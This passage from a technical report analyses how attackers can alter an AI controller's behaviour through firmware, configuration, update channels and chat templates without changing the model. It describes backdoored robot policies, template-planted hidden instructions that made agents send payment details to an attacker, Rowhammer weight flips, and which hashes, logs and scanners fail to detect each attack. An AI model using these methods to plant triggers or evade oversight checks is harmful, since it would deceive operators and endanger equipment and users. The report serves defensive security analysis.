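# Firmware-to-policy attack chains: changing an AI controller's behaviour through the layers around its model

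## The parts of an AI-controlled system around the model

An AI controller is a system in which a learned model chooses actions that software or machinery then carries out. Examples include neural networks that run data centre cooling and robots that turn camera images into arm movements. The model is a policy, meaning a rule that turns observations into actions, and here it is usually a trained neural network. The ordinary engineering around it, such as sensors, network links, settings files, user accounts and update servers, determines what the policy receives, which model file the computer loads, and what happens to the output.

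An attacker who controls the parts of the system around the model can change what the system does without finding any weakness in the model. A firmware-to-policy attack chain is one way to do this. Firmware is the software stored in a device that starts it and runs its hardware, and an attack chain is a sequence of compromises in which each step gives the access needed for the next. The chain ends in a change to physical behaviour, such as a fan slowing when it should speed up. The model may still pass every test its developers wrote.

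The basic control scheme is much older than neural networks. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it in its 2023 guide to the security of operational technology (computers that monitor or run physical equipment). A sensor measures a physical property. A controller uses the measurement and a set point (the value the operator wants) to compute a command, which an actuator such as a valve or motor carries out. In a closed loop, the next measurement reflects the effect of that action. An AI controller uses a trained policy in place of a fixed formula, or on top of one.

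### A server hall

In a hypothetical server hall, a neural network takes in air temperatures and sets the speed of the cooling fans. The hall's design follows a real one. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that controlled air-cooling units in two rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The network was trained on 15 to 20 months of the rooms' operating records using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outcomes. Over about 2,000 hours in 2024, the rooms used 14 to 21 per cent less cooling energy under its control than under the conventional controllers, with no observed breach of the temperature limits.

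Meta uses reinforcement learning to control cooling in its data centres. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a Meta pilot, begun in 2021, that cut supply-fan energy use by 20 per cent. According to Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), the company has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centres.

Suppose the air in front of one rack in the hall is at 24°C. The sensor produces an electrical signal, which its firmware converts to degrees using stored values called its calibration. Altered firmware or calibration produces a wrong temperature in a correctly formatted message. The operating system then receives the reading through a driver, the program it uses to communicate with a device. A faulty or malicious driver can drop the reading, delay it or attach it to the wrong rack.

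The reading then passes through middleware, the software that carries messages between sensors, model and actuators. The hall uses a message bus, a shared channel on which some programs publish readings and others pick them up. The data took a longer route in Zhan and colleagues' system, where the building's management system supplied them, a database stored them, and a local server sent them to the policy every five minutes. Anyone who can write data at any of those stages can change what the policy receives.

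Before sensor readings reach the network, a preprocessing program discards bad samples, spaces the rest evenly in time and rescales them. Zhan and colleagues rescaled each temperature *s* to (*s* − min) / (max − min), with bounds of 1°C and 40°C, so 24°C becomes 23/39, or about 0.59. If someone raises the upper bound in the settings file to 60°C without changing the network, 24°C becomes 23/59, or about 0.39, which represented roughly 16°C in training. A dangerous 40°C would reach the network as the value that represented about 27°C in training.

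The policy in those rooms took in about 80 values and, for a room with 11 cooling units, set a fan speed and a valve opening for each unit, 22 outputs in all. A fan's power consumption rises with the cube of its speed, so a fan at 80 per cent speed uses only about half the power, and the training reward included that saving. A network that receives a reading of 16°C will probably slow the fans, which would be correct if the reading were accurate.

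The policy's output goes through two more steps before the equipment responds. First, Zhan and colleagues averaged each output with the previous four to avoid jerky commands. At five-minute intervals, a sudden change in the policy's output takes 20 minutes to come through in full, and a longer or shorter averaging window would make the same network control the room quite differently. The second step is a limit check, which in the hall keeps the fans from dropping below 30 per cent speed. This check enforces part of the operating envelope, which is the set of limits on states and actions enforced outside the model.

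A limit of this kind differs from a penalty in training, though the two are easy to confuse. Zhan and colleagues' reward penalised cold-aisle temperatures above a safety threshold, and the operational limit in those rooms was 25°C. The penalty makes the policy tend to keep the room cool, but it cannot stop a particular command. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that one method, which imitated existing control and corrected the policy's actions afterwards, produced far fewer thermal violations than shaping the reward did.

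Finally, the command reaches the fan controller, whose own firmware translates "45 per cent" into a motor speed. Altered firmware could run the motor at another speed while still reporting 45 per cent. The air warms or cools, and the sensor measures the result a few minutes later. This feedback lets a policy with accurate sensors correct for a fan that underperforms, but if the readings are false, each new action is also based on them and the error can grow.

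Some parts of the hall are outside this path but still control it. Staff log in to change set points and limits or to switch the fans to manual. An update server delivers new firmware, software and models. The server, its keys and its procedures together form the update channel. Configuration is the set of values and instructions a program reads that change its behaviour without changing its code or the model's weights. It is stored in files on several machines. A cut-out with its own probe and wiring forces the fans to full speed at 32°C, then shuts the servers down if the air stays hot.

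| Part of the hall | What it does | What a change there can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware in sensors, fan controllers and the policy's server | Starts each device and runs its hardware | Reported temperatures, actual fan speeds, the software on the server |
| Configuration files | Hold calibration, scaling bounds, the averaging window and fan limits | The meaning of the numbers going into and out of the policy |
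| Message bus | Carries readings and commands | Which messages arrive, and when |
| Update server | Delivers firmware, software and model files | Any program in the hall, including the policy itself |
| Operator accounts | Let staff change settings and approve updates | Whatever the account's permissions cover |
| Over-temperature cut-out | Takes over above 32°C | Whether anything limits the damage after the rest has failed |

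Zhan and colleagues designed their system so that engineers could collect new operating data every few months and retrain the policy on it. The update server then delivers new model files routinely, and today's sensor readings become part of the training data for the next policy. Retraining therefore forms a second, slower loop around the control loop, with each cycle taking months.

### Hashes, signatures and permissions

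Most of the links above cross a trust boundary, a point where one component accepts data or commands from another that it does not control. Engineers protect these boundaries with a few standard tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. According to NIST's glossary, changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different result. The hall's operator can compute the hash of a new model file and compare it with the one the developer published. This catches any change to the file, as long as the operator gets the published hash by a route the attacker cannot also tamper with.

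A digital signature removes much of that difficulty. The developer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, the private key signs the data and the public key verifies the signature. An attacker can swap the file but cannot produce a valid signature for the new one without the private key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved exactly these data, but not that the model will cool the room or that the developer is still the only one with the key. It also does not hide the file's contents.

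People and devices need checks too. The *Authentication* entry from OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, uses NIST's wording to define authentication as "verifying the identity of a user, process, or device". NIST defines authorisation as permission to use a particular resource. When a technician logs in to the hall's control screen, the password authenticates her. Authorisation determines whether she may then lower the minimum fan speed or only look at the temperatures. A thief with her password can do whatever she is authorised to do, so an account with needlessly broad permissions is more useful to an attacker.

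### Four layers and their interfaces

Lists of parts get long, and researchers have tried to group them. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and other machines that combine learned models with physical action, use four layers:

1. The physical interaction layer holds sensors, actuators, power supply and low-level communication.
2. The system and middleware layer holds operating systems, drivers and the software that passes messages.
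3. The algorithm and decision layer holds perception, planning, control and the learned models.
4. The cloud-edge and data layer holds training infrastructure, shared datasets and the pipelines that deliver updates.

Drivers and low-level signals link layer 1 to layer 2. Message-passing interfaces link layer 2 to layer 3, and network connections for remote services, updates and monitoring data link layer 3 to layer 4. The survey was written with robots and vehicles in mind, but its layers fit the hall well enough. The hall's probes and fans belong to layer 1, its message bus to layer 2, the policy to layer 3 and the update server to layer 4.

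The scheme is meant to trace how attacks move through the system, and Feng and colleagues give three example routes. In the first, false laser signals at a sensor produce a phantom obstacle, and the machine brakes hard. In the second, an unauthenticated participant in the middleware sends a speed command that bypasses the policy. In the third, poisoned training data or a compromised update plants hidden behaviour in the model's weights, which a later scene triggers. They present these routes as illustrations, not a full classification, and their four layers as one of several possible decompositions.

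Firmware and operator accounts in the hall don't fit neatly into the four layers. Feng and colleagues treat firmware manipulation as a hardware attack, which places it at the bottom of the stack, but the server that runs the policy also has firmware, underneath everything in layer 3. Operator accounts have no layer of their own, although one account may have access to all four.

Other authors divide the system differently. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 89 papers on the security of humanoid and related robots and identified seven layers: physical, sensing, data processing, middleware, decision-making, application and social interface. More usefully, they found that security problems kept turning up at the boundaries between layers, for example where an analogue signal becomes digital data. They argue that this reflects how robots are built and not merely what researchers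 chose to study. A literature review cannot really settle that, since it only contains what researchers chose to study. Still, the finding matches the walk through the hall, where nearly every opportunity arose at a handover.

### Where learned models run in industrial plants

The Purdue model ranks the computers in factories, power stations and waterworks by their distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives examples of established and potential AI uses at each level of the model. Nine government agencies from seven countries wrote the guidance, with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed first.

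| Purdue level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | Lightweight pre-trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing load or keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control systems and operator screens for one process or line | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
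| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and data archives | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT | Language models and agents for business processes; joint analysis of plant and IT data |

Predictive models, trained on measurements to forecast or classify, typically run at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, typically run at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant. CISA and its partners say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in such environments. In robots, however, Feng and colleagues describe models that combine vision, language and action and already drive the machine's high-level behaviour.

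Most of the uses in the agencies' table are advisory, such as a model that detects a worn bearing and leaves a person to decide what to do. Only the level 1 entry comes close to direct control, whereas the hall's policy would probably belong at level 2 because it supervises a set of fan controllers. The table lists examples rather than counting installations, so it is not evidence that learned control is rare. It is consistent with the agencies' general caution, which includes keeping a human in the loop and a way back to conventional automation, and with their reminder that ordinary cybersecurity risks remain.

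Where a learned policy does control equipment, it often shares control with a conventional system. In Meta's pilot, the network chose only the set point for the airflow. The existing building management system ran the mechanical equipment, within limits of 18 to 30°C and 13 to 80 per cent relative humidity. NIST calls such loops nested, because one loop supplies the set point for another. Zhan and colleagues' policy commanded fans and valves directly, but at first the data centre's operator let it control only 4 of the 11 units in one room. Conventional PID controllers, which compute a correction from the size, history and rate of change of the error, ran the others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments in two commercial buildings where the old controller was set to take over whenever the learned one had no safe action left.

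An attacker can change how fast the fans turn in a mixed system without altering the neural network, by retuning the conventional loop beneath it or changing the value at which the old controller takes over. It is therefore premature to say "the AI overheated the room" before someone has established which part issued the command.

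## What it means to change behaviour without touching the model

One line of notation covers the path from the temperature probe to the fans in the server hall:

*u* = *E*(*p*(*s*(*y*)))

The raw measurement *y* is the probe's electrical signal. The function *s* covers sensing and preprocessing, including calibration, the message bus and rescaling. The loaded policy *p* turns the result into a fan speed, the operating envelope *E* clips that speed to the permitted range, and *u* is the command sent to the fan controller. The averaging step that Zhan and colleagues placed after their policy belongs with *E* here.

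An attacker who wants a different *u* can target the inputs, the loaded policy or the envelope. When developers test the policy alone, they choose some inputs, run the model on them and check the outputs. Even a perfect score does not establish that the hall's probes are correctly calibrated, that nobody has changed the fan limits, or that the server has loaded the model that passed.

### Three routes to the same fan speed

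Suppose the approved policy is a straight line instead of a neural network:

fan speed = 30 + 10 × (*T* − 22) per cent

*T* is the temperature in °C that the policy receives, and the envelope keeps the result between 30 and 100 per cent. At a true 27°C the fans run at 30 + 10 × 5 = 80 per cent. Any one of these changes brings them down to 50:

- A calibration offset of −3 degrees turns 27°C into a reading of 24°C, and the policy returns 30 + 10 × 2 = 50.
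- The server loads an older policy with a slope of 4 instead of 10, which returns 30 + 4 × 5 = 50.
- Someone lowers the maximum fan speed to 50 per cent. The policy still returns 80, and the envelope cuts it to 50.

| Change | Policy's input | Policy's output | Command | What the air does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27°C | 80% | 80% | Stays at 27°C |
| Offset of −3 degrees | 24°C | 50% | 50% | Settles at 30°C, displayed as 27°C |
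| Older policy | 27°C | 50% | 50% | Warms to 32°C, where the cut-out takes over |
| Cap of 50 per cent | 27°C | 80% | 50% | Warms to 32°C sooner, where the cut-out takes over |

A log of the values between the steps helps an engineer tell the cases apart. The lowered cap is the easiest to find, because the log shows an output of 80 and a command of 50. An engineer can find the older policy by giving the logged 27°C to a trusted copy of the approved model, which returns 80. Neither check reveals the offset, because 50 per cent is the right output for an input of 24°C. To find it, the engineer needs a second thermometer or a trusted record of the calibration values.

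If there is no log, watching the fans at another temperature can help tell these cases apart. At a true 25°C, the fans run at 60 per cent under the approved policy, 30 with the offset, 42 under the older policy and 50 with the cap.

The last column of the table depends on the closed loop. Suppose the servers give off enough heat that the fans must run at 80 per cent to hold the air steady, whatever its temperature. At 50 per cent the air warms, and the reading rises with it, 3 degrees lower because of the offset, until the reading reaches 27°C and the fans reach 80 per cent. The room then stays at a true 30°C. The operators' screen shows 27°C and 80 per cent, as it did before the attack, and the cut-out does not trip because its threshold is 32°C.

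The older policy would not run the fans at 80 per cent until 34.5°C. At 32°C it runs them at only 70 per cent, and the cut-out takes over. Under the lowered cap the fans stay at 50 per cent however hot the room gets, so the cut-out acts earlier. The cut-out therefore detects two of the three changes but not the offset, which the log and the model comparison also fail to detect. It still limits the damage the offset can do, since an offset of 5 degrees or more would push the true temperature to 32°C, where the cut-out acts.

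A real policy depends less on a single probe than this one does. Zhan and colleagues' network had dozens of other inputs, so one false reading would probably move the fans less. Changing scaling bounds that many probes share would avoid this limit because it would alter many inputs at once.

### Two meanings of "untouched"

An operator who says that nobody touched the model may mean that the approved weights are running but something around them has changed, as with the offset and the cap. She may also mean that the approved weights are intact on disk, which can be true while the server runs different ones. This happens with the older policy if the current file is still in its folder. Hashing that file gives a clean result in all three cases, because the hash checks only the stored file and not what the computer has loaded.

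The distinction matters most when the model runs on someone else's machine, as it does for customers who pay for access to a language model over the internet. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a dishonest provider that answers only some requests with a cheaper substitute, while an auditor sees only the returned text. Honest providers also differ in their default instructions, randomness settings and software, so an auditor who compares the service with a single reference copy can mistake a difference in settings for a substituted model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) adds that a provider could recognise an auditor's unusual queries and send them to the genuine model.

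Both papers concern chatbots and similar services, but a hall that rented its policy from a remote server would be in the same position. Changing the default instructions changes *s* and substituting another model changes *p*, but the customer sees only *u* in either case.

A workable definition has to include both meanings. An attack changes behaviour without touching the model if it changes *s*, *E* or which *p* is running, while the model the developers approved stays as they tested it. Retesting the approved model would find nothing wrong.

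### Cases at the edge of the definition

Rolling a controller back to an old approved model counts as changing its behaviour without touching the model, because the attacker changes which model runs but leaves both the old and current models unaltered. The old file may still carry a valid digital signature, because the developers once approved it.

Swapping the model file also counts as changing behaviour without touching the model, even though it replaces the model entirely, because the attacker needs access to the server's storage or its updates and doesn't need any weakness in the approved model. A swap is easier to detect than a rollback because the new file matches no approved hash.

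Attacks that alter the weights in memory are the hardest to fit within the definition. The file on disk is correct and the server loads it correctly, but the copy in memory then changes. Researchers have done this with Rowhammer, a hardware fault in which very frequent access to one row of a memory chip disturbs the neighbouring rows and flips bits there. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed this in *GPUHammer* on an Nvidia graphics processor running five image classifiers. A single flipped bit lowered accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points. On the project's website, the team describes a fall from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

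One flipped bit can have a large effect because of how computers store numbers. In the 16-bit format that Lin and colleagues attacked, flipping the top bit of the exponent changes a weight of 0.5 to 32,768.

Such damage is crude, and an operator would soon notice it. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler attack that uses only bit flips to create a hidden trigger. In tests on two small image classifiers and three memory chips, inputs containing the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label close to 90 per cent of the time, while accuracy on normal inputs stayed above 83 per cent.

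Both teams assumed that the attacker could already run programs on the same hardware as the victim. This is realistic on a shared cloud machine, but much less so on a dedicated server in a plant. Lin and colleagues also assumed that error-correcting memory was off. Turning it on can mitigate the attack but can reduce speed by up to 10 per cent.

These attacks meet the definition only in its second sense, because the approved weights stay intact on disk while different weights run. Anyone who takes "the model" to mean the weights in memory could reasonably exclude them. The practical reason for including them is that no test or hash of the approved file can reveal them.

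A model trained with a hidden trigger falls outside this category because the fault was in *p* before anyone approved it. The approved weights are running, and nothing around them has changed. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a backdoored control policy as one that behaves normally on benign inputs and carries out the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears. *StepTrigger* (2026) points out that standard validation may miss the backdoor because the model behaves normally whenever the trigger is absent.

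*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on two commercial robot arms. The researchers altered five of the human demonstrations used to train a policy, a tenth of the set, so that an ordinary workshop object in the camera's view would trigger a planted failure, such as dropping a screw while lifting it. The arms sorted and packed correctly in 8 to 10 of 10 runs without the object, and carried out the planted failure in 8 to 10 of 10 runs with it.

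Ten runs per setting is a small sample, but the effect is hard to attribute to chance. The planted movements stayed within the arms' physical limits, so an envelope that checks only speed and force would let them through. Further training on clean data did little to disable the trigger, which still worked in 3 or 4 of 5 runs.

A misleading sticker in view of the camera is outside too, because it changes *y*. The camera captures the scene accurately, but the model misinterprets it. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), the language model GPT-4o planned a small robot arm's movements from camera images. A nearby artwork containing the words "stop look around" made it raise a false safety alert and refuse a legitimate request. The same setup ignored a handwritten warning that the paint on a toy was still wet. Having a robot disregard all writing would therefore not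 make it safe, because some signs give warnings it should follow.

Prompt injection is the equivalent for text. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or code comment, and a language model reads and follows them. It is normally outside the scope of this report, because the text arrives as ordinary content through a channel that works as designed.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) isolates this kind of cause experimentally. The researchers replayed 43 attacks hidden in text on the code-sharing site GitHub offline against five models, then ran each item again with the hidden text removed. They counted an action as compliance only if it appeared in the first run and not in the second. Because the task and the model stayed the same, only the hidden text could explain the difference.

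The answer is different if the attacker plants the instruction in the software that prepares the model's input, because that changes *s*. Chat templates are the best-documented example.

### Chat templates

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. On every request, a small program called a chat template turns the conversation into that sequence and labels the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. GGUF, a popular file format for models that people run on their own computers, stores the template in the same file as the weights.

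Two studies first released in February 2026 examined the effects of altering a model's template while leaving its weights alone. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) treats a distributed model as a pair (θ, *T*), where θ is the weights and *T* is the template. The attacker takes a legitimate model, replaces *T* and republishes the file. If the user's latest message contains an everyday phrase chosen by the attacker, the altered template adds a hidden instruction at the start of the system prompt. Otherwise, it produces the same text as the original template.

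Fogel and colleagues tested 18 open models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions with the original template and with the altered one, in each case both with and without the phrase. With the original template and no phrase, average accuracy was 90 per cent. The phrase alone or the altered template alone changed accuracy by less than 2 points on average. Together they reduced it to 15 per cent, and the wrong answers were fluent and plausible.

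Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell to 0.2 per cent, while Qwen3-4B still answered 68 per cent correctly. Within the Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma families, accuracy fell further in larger models. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions more faithfully also do so when the instructions are hidden, though they say their data do not establish a cause. When they repeated the tests on three of the models, using four different programs to run each model, the results differed by less than 5 per cent on average.

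The same technique worked on agents, which are language models that take actions through software tools. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, the hidden instruction took effect in 61, 69 and 19 per cent of triggered runs for three models. Without the trigger phrase, it took effect in at most 0.8 per cent of runs. A standard defence that marks outside content as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the instruction was already in the system prompt.

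In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent fake payment details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials, then completed the purchase as usual. Both studies tested agents that operated software, not controllers of physical equipment.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, found similar effects in text classification, where the hidden instruction told the model to give a certain label whenever the trigger appeared. They tested six open models and three closed ones. They could not alter the closed models' templates, so they put the same instruction in the system prompt instead. Those results show how well the closed models obey the instruction, but not that anyone could plant it there.

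Success rates reached 100 per cent, but on a task with two possible labels, half the answers would carry the target label anyway. Some combinations of open model and dataset stayed at or below chance, while the closed models mostly gave the target label almost every time.

Wang and colleagues class their attack as a form of prompt injection, which fairly describes its effect on the model. The defences differ, however, because an instruction that the template adds never passes through a filter on user messages or web pages.

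Platform scans did not detect the alterations in either study. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, and its scanners flagged none of them. The scanners look for malware and for files that run unsafe code when loaded. *PAIT GGUF 101*, a note on GGUF templates from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, also deals with code that could run on the host computer, and recommends processing the template in a sandbox. A template that only adds a sentence to the prompt passes such checks because it does nothing unsafe to the computer.

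Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to judge 40 malicious templates, five times each. It flagged only 5 of the 40 even once.

Fogel and colleagues reported the issue in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system, and LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, said that users are responsible for reviewing what they download.

It is less clear whether criminals have used the technique. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* examined templates from about 156,000 GGUF files on Hugging Face in early 2026, found none that were malicious, and called the risk "plausible but currently unexploited". But it may have missed some variants. It reduced the files to about 50 templates worth reading, while Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates on the site in April 2026.

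*Canary* (2026), an anonymous audit of 185,000 models, reports 24 dangerous templates. Twenty were written to run code on the host, and the other four only altered the model's behaviour. The one example it quotes comes from a repository with "test" in its name, so it could well be an experiment. On this evidence, altered templates are rare in public files and may not have harmed anyone yet.

One advantage for defenders is that templates are readable text. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation*, the company's own account of its work with Fogel and colleagues, argues that anyone who reads a template can spot the added condition. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that compares a downloaded template with the publisher's original. But companies often customise templates for good reasons, and the comparison would flag those changes too. Automatic searches for suspicious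 patterns avoid some of these false alarms, but a careful attacker can disguise the pattern.

Checking a model's weights will not reveal changes to its template, because these leave no trace in the model's parameters, as *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the weight edits it tested could remain visible in a comparison with reference weights, but it did not show that every such edit would. An operator needs trusted copies of both the weights and the template, and a signature that covers only the weights would not protect the template.

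### Trojaned controllers

A template backdoor is a written rule, but the hidden behaviour in a trojaned neural controller is in trained weights, where nobody can simply read it. Zhang and colleagues put it there through the training data. Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026) added it after training in *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, using a simulated two-wheeled robot that checks stock in a shop.

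The robot's main network takes in its position, heading and destination and sets the speed of each wheel. Younesi and colleagues trained a second, smaller network on the same five inputs to output a single multiplier, *m*, that scales both wheel speeds. Almost everywhere, *m* is close to 1 and the robot drives normally. Inside a 20-by-20-centimetre square at the charging station, one version of the attack drops *m* to about 0, and the robot stops just short of its charger. Another version raises *m* to 10, and the robot surges forward.

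The attacker in this scenario inserts the extra network through a compromised supply chain or software update, and the main network's weights never change. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' arms, this case fits the definition, because the robot runs the product of two networks but its developers approved only one. A speed limit outside the model would reduce the surge but not prevent the stop, since zero is a permitted speed. A technician would probably mistake the stop for an ordinary breakdown.

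Younesi and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code could do the same job, but argue that an auditor would find that code more easily. The template studies suggest that this is true only if someone inspects the code. Hashing the main network's file would not expose the second network, so the check has to cover everything on the robot that helps compute the wheel speeds.

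## Firmware, and how a machine shows what it is running

Firmware runs first when a device powers up. It starts the operating system, which starts the middleware, the preprocessing program and the policy, so all the software that computes a robot's wheel speeds or a hall's fan speeds depends on it. A technician who suspects an intrusion may wipe the server's disk and reinstall the software on it, but firmware usually sits in a separate memory chip on the circuit board, which the reinstallation doesn't reach.

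Operators also depend on firmware for most of what they know about their equipment. A device's firmware turns the voltage in a temperature probe or the revolutions of a fan into the numbers operators see. If the firmware is wrong, any log built on those numbers will be wrong too.

### Where firmware sits in the server hall

The server that runs the policy has two sets of firmware. One starts the main processor, and the other runs the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server's circuit board that lets staff monitor, restart and reinstall the server remotely. Each probe and fan controller also has a small processor with its own firmware.

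| Firmware | Route to the policy's inputs | Route to the loaded policy | Route to the limits and the fans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main processor | Starts an altered operating system that changes readings | The altered system loads another model | Changes any limit that the same server enforces |
| Management controller | Rewrites the main processor's firmware or software | Same route; it can also keep the server from running | Same route |
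| Temperature probe | Reports a false temperature | None directly, though false readings can enter the next training set | Misleads any limit that relies on the same probe |
| Fan controller | Reports a false fan speed | None directly | Runs the motor at a speed nobody commanded |

The fan controller is easy to overlook because the formula *u* = *E*(*p*(*s*(*y*))) ends at the command *u*, before this firmware acts. Suppose altered firmware turns the fans at a fraction *k* of the commanded speed but reports the commanded speed. The fans in the earlier example must turn at 80 per cent to hold the air temperature steady, so the command must rise to 80/*k* per cent. With *k* = 0.9, it settles at about 89 per cent, which the straight-line policy reaches at 27.9°C, less than a degree above normal. With *k* = 0.8, the policy has to command full speed, which it does at 29°C. Below 0.8, no permitted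 command is enough, and the air warms until the cut-out acts at 32°C.

The logs would show a correct temperature, a correct policy output and a fan speed that matched the command. A separate electricity meter would reveal the difference, because fans turning at 60 per cent of full speed draw only about a fifth of their full power. Feng and colleagues cite research that detected malware on medical devices in this way, although an odd reading alone is not enough to tell an attack from a fault.

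The same position is more dangerous in a robot. Feng and colleagues describe how an attacker who controls a motor drive can override the learned model's commands and switch off the drive's limits on speed and force. A decision at a higher control layer to avoid a collision then has no effect.

### A rewritten chip in a Jeep

The best-known demonstration of firmware as a route to physical control involved conventional automation, with no learned controller. Security researchers Valasek and Miller (2015) bought a 2014 Jeep Cherokee and took control of some of its functions over the mobile phone network. They reported the work in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*.

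The main chip in the Jeep's radio ran the touchscreen and had the phone connection. It could not send messages on the network that links the car's control units, but a second chip could. Valasek and Miller reached the main chip through a service that required no authentication. The main chip could update the second chip's firmware, and the second chip did not check for a digital signature, so they installed a version rewritten to pass their messages on to the vehicle network. This let them affect the engine, brakes and steering.

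Separating the two chips did not stop the attack, because one chip could rewrite the other's firmware. A signature check would have blocked this attack, though perhaps not every other one. Valasek and Miller also noticed apparent memory errors in how the second chip handled messages, but they did not need those errors and never tested them.

According to NHTSA's *Investigation* (2015), a record from the US road safety regulator, the phone company closed the open connection on 22 July 2015. A day later, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles and arranged to post their owners a USB drive with an update. The record lists no crashes or injuries. Valasek and Miller had estimated from network scans that between 292,000 and 471,000 vehicles were vulnerable, and later acknowledged that this seemed low.

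Closing the connection protected every car from long-range attacks immediately, but installing the update took much longer. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016), 1,134,759 of 1,416,709 vehicles had received the remedy by July 2016, a year after the recall, which left about one in five without it.

### Attacks on server-management firmware

Criminals or spies have since exploited a flaw in the kind of firmware that the hall's server would contain. The flaw was in MegaRAC, AMI's widely used software for management controllers. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, disclosed it in March 2025. It let an attacker bypass MegaRAC's login, including remotely, and The Hacker News (2025) reported a severity score of 10 out of 10.

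CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June, citing evidence of active exploitation. It was the first management-controller flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, the entry in the US vulnerability database, gives a deadline of 16 July to apply the vendor's remedy or stop using the product.

A management controller runs outside the operating system and has access to the whole server. According to Eclypsium, an intruder who controls one could rewrite the server's boot firmware, restart the server endlessly or damage it with excessive voltage. AI data centres also use these controllers to monitor processor temperature and power consumption, so a compromised controller could both disrupt a machine and misreport its condition.

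Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, and its tone is alarmed. But in 2019 it showed that malicious management firmware could stay on a rented cloud server after the server passed to the next customer, which is good evidence that wiping the disk does not remove such firmware. Neither CISA's notice nor Eclypsium's account names a victim of the 2025 attacks or describes an effect on an AI controller.

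### Secure boot, and flaws in robot computers

Secure boot is the standard defence against rewritten boot firmware. It begins with a root of trust, the component that is assumed to be correct and that all other checks depend on. The root of trust is usually a small amount of code permanently fixed in the processor at the factory, called the boot ROM, along with data that identifies the approved public key. The boot ROM checks the signature on the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, and runs it only if the signature is valid. The bootloader then does the same for the operating system's kernel.

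Secure boot's chain of checks normally ends with the operating system. Feng and colleagues note that a robot's model weights usually load after boot and need a separate check. A robot with perfect secure boot could therefore start a genuine operating system and still load the wrong policy.

Researchers have recently found flaws at several points along this chain. In the December 2025 talk *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, Katze described one in the USB recovery mode of Nvidia's Tegra X2 chip. The flaw is in the boot ROM, which cannot change after manufacture, so no update can repair it. Katze started with an augmented-reality headset whose maker had switched off the servers it needed, then found that the same attack worked on Tesla's Autopilot 2 and 2.5 computers. Katze demonstrated control of the computer but did not claim to have changed how a car drives.

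A bootloader can also fail while it is still checking software. The Hacker News' *Six New U-Boot Flaws Could Let Malicious Images Crash Devices* (2026) describes flaws that the security company Binarly found in U-Boot, a bootloader used in routers, cameras and server-management chips. An attacker could trigger each of the six before U-Boot had verified the software's signature. Four only crash the device, but two could let the attacker's code run. Most of the faulty code dated from 2013. An attacker must first place a file where U-Boot will read it, and there were no reports of real attacks.

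Several of the other findings concern Jetson, Nvidia's family of small computers for running models in robots, drones and industrial machines. GCVE's *CVE-2024-0148* (2025) records a flaw that could let a recovery mode load untrusted code. NVD's *CVE-2026-24154* (March 2026) records another in the start-up software that runs just before the main operating system. Exploiting either flaw requires physical access to the device.

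In *Security Advisory*, Kaiser reported a related flaw that his team at the security company ONEKEY found in May 2026. Nvidia's start-up script trusted a settings file that someone with physical access could alter. Altering it gave the attacker full control early in the boot process and the key to the encrypted disk, where a robot's model would normally be stored. Secure boot did not prevent this, because the script was genuine Nvidia code. When Kaiser published in September, Nvidia had fixed three of the four affected software branches.

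These attacks need physical access, so they are much harder to carry out against a locked server hall than against a robot. Surve and colleagues observe that humanoid robots work in hospitals and public venues, where strangers can walk up to them. They also name the Jetson Orin as a potential target, although in 2025 they knew of no major public attack on a humanoid.

### Protecting, detecting and recovering

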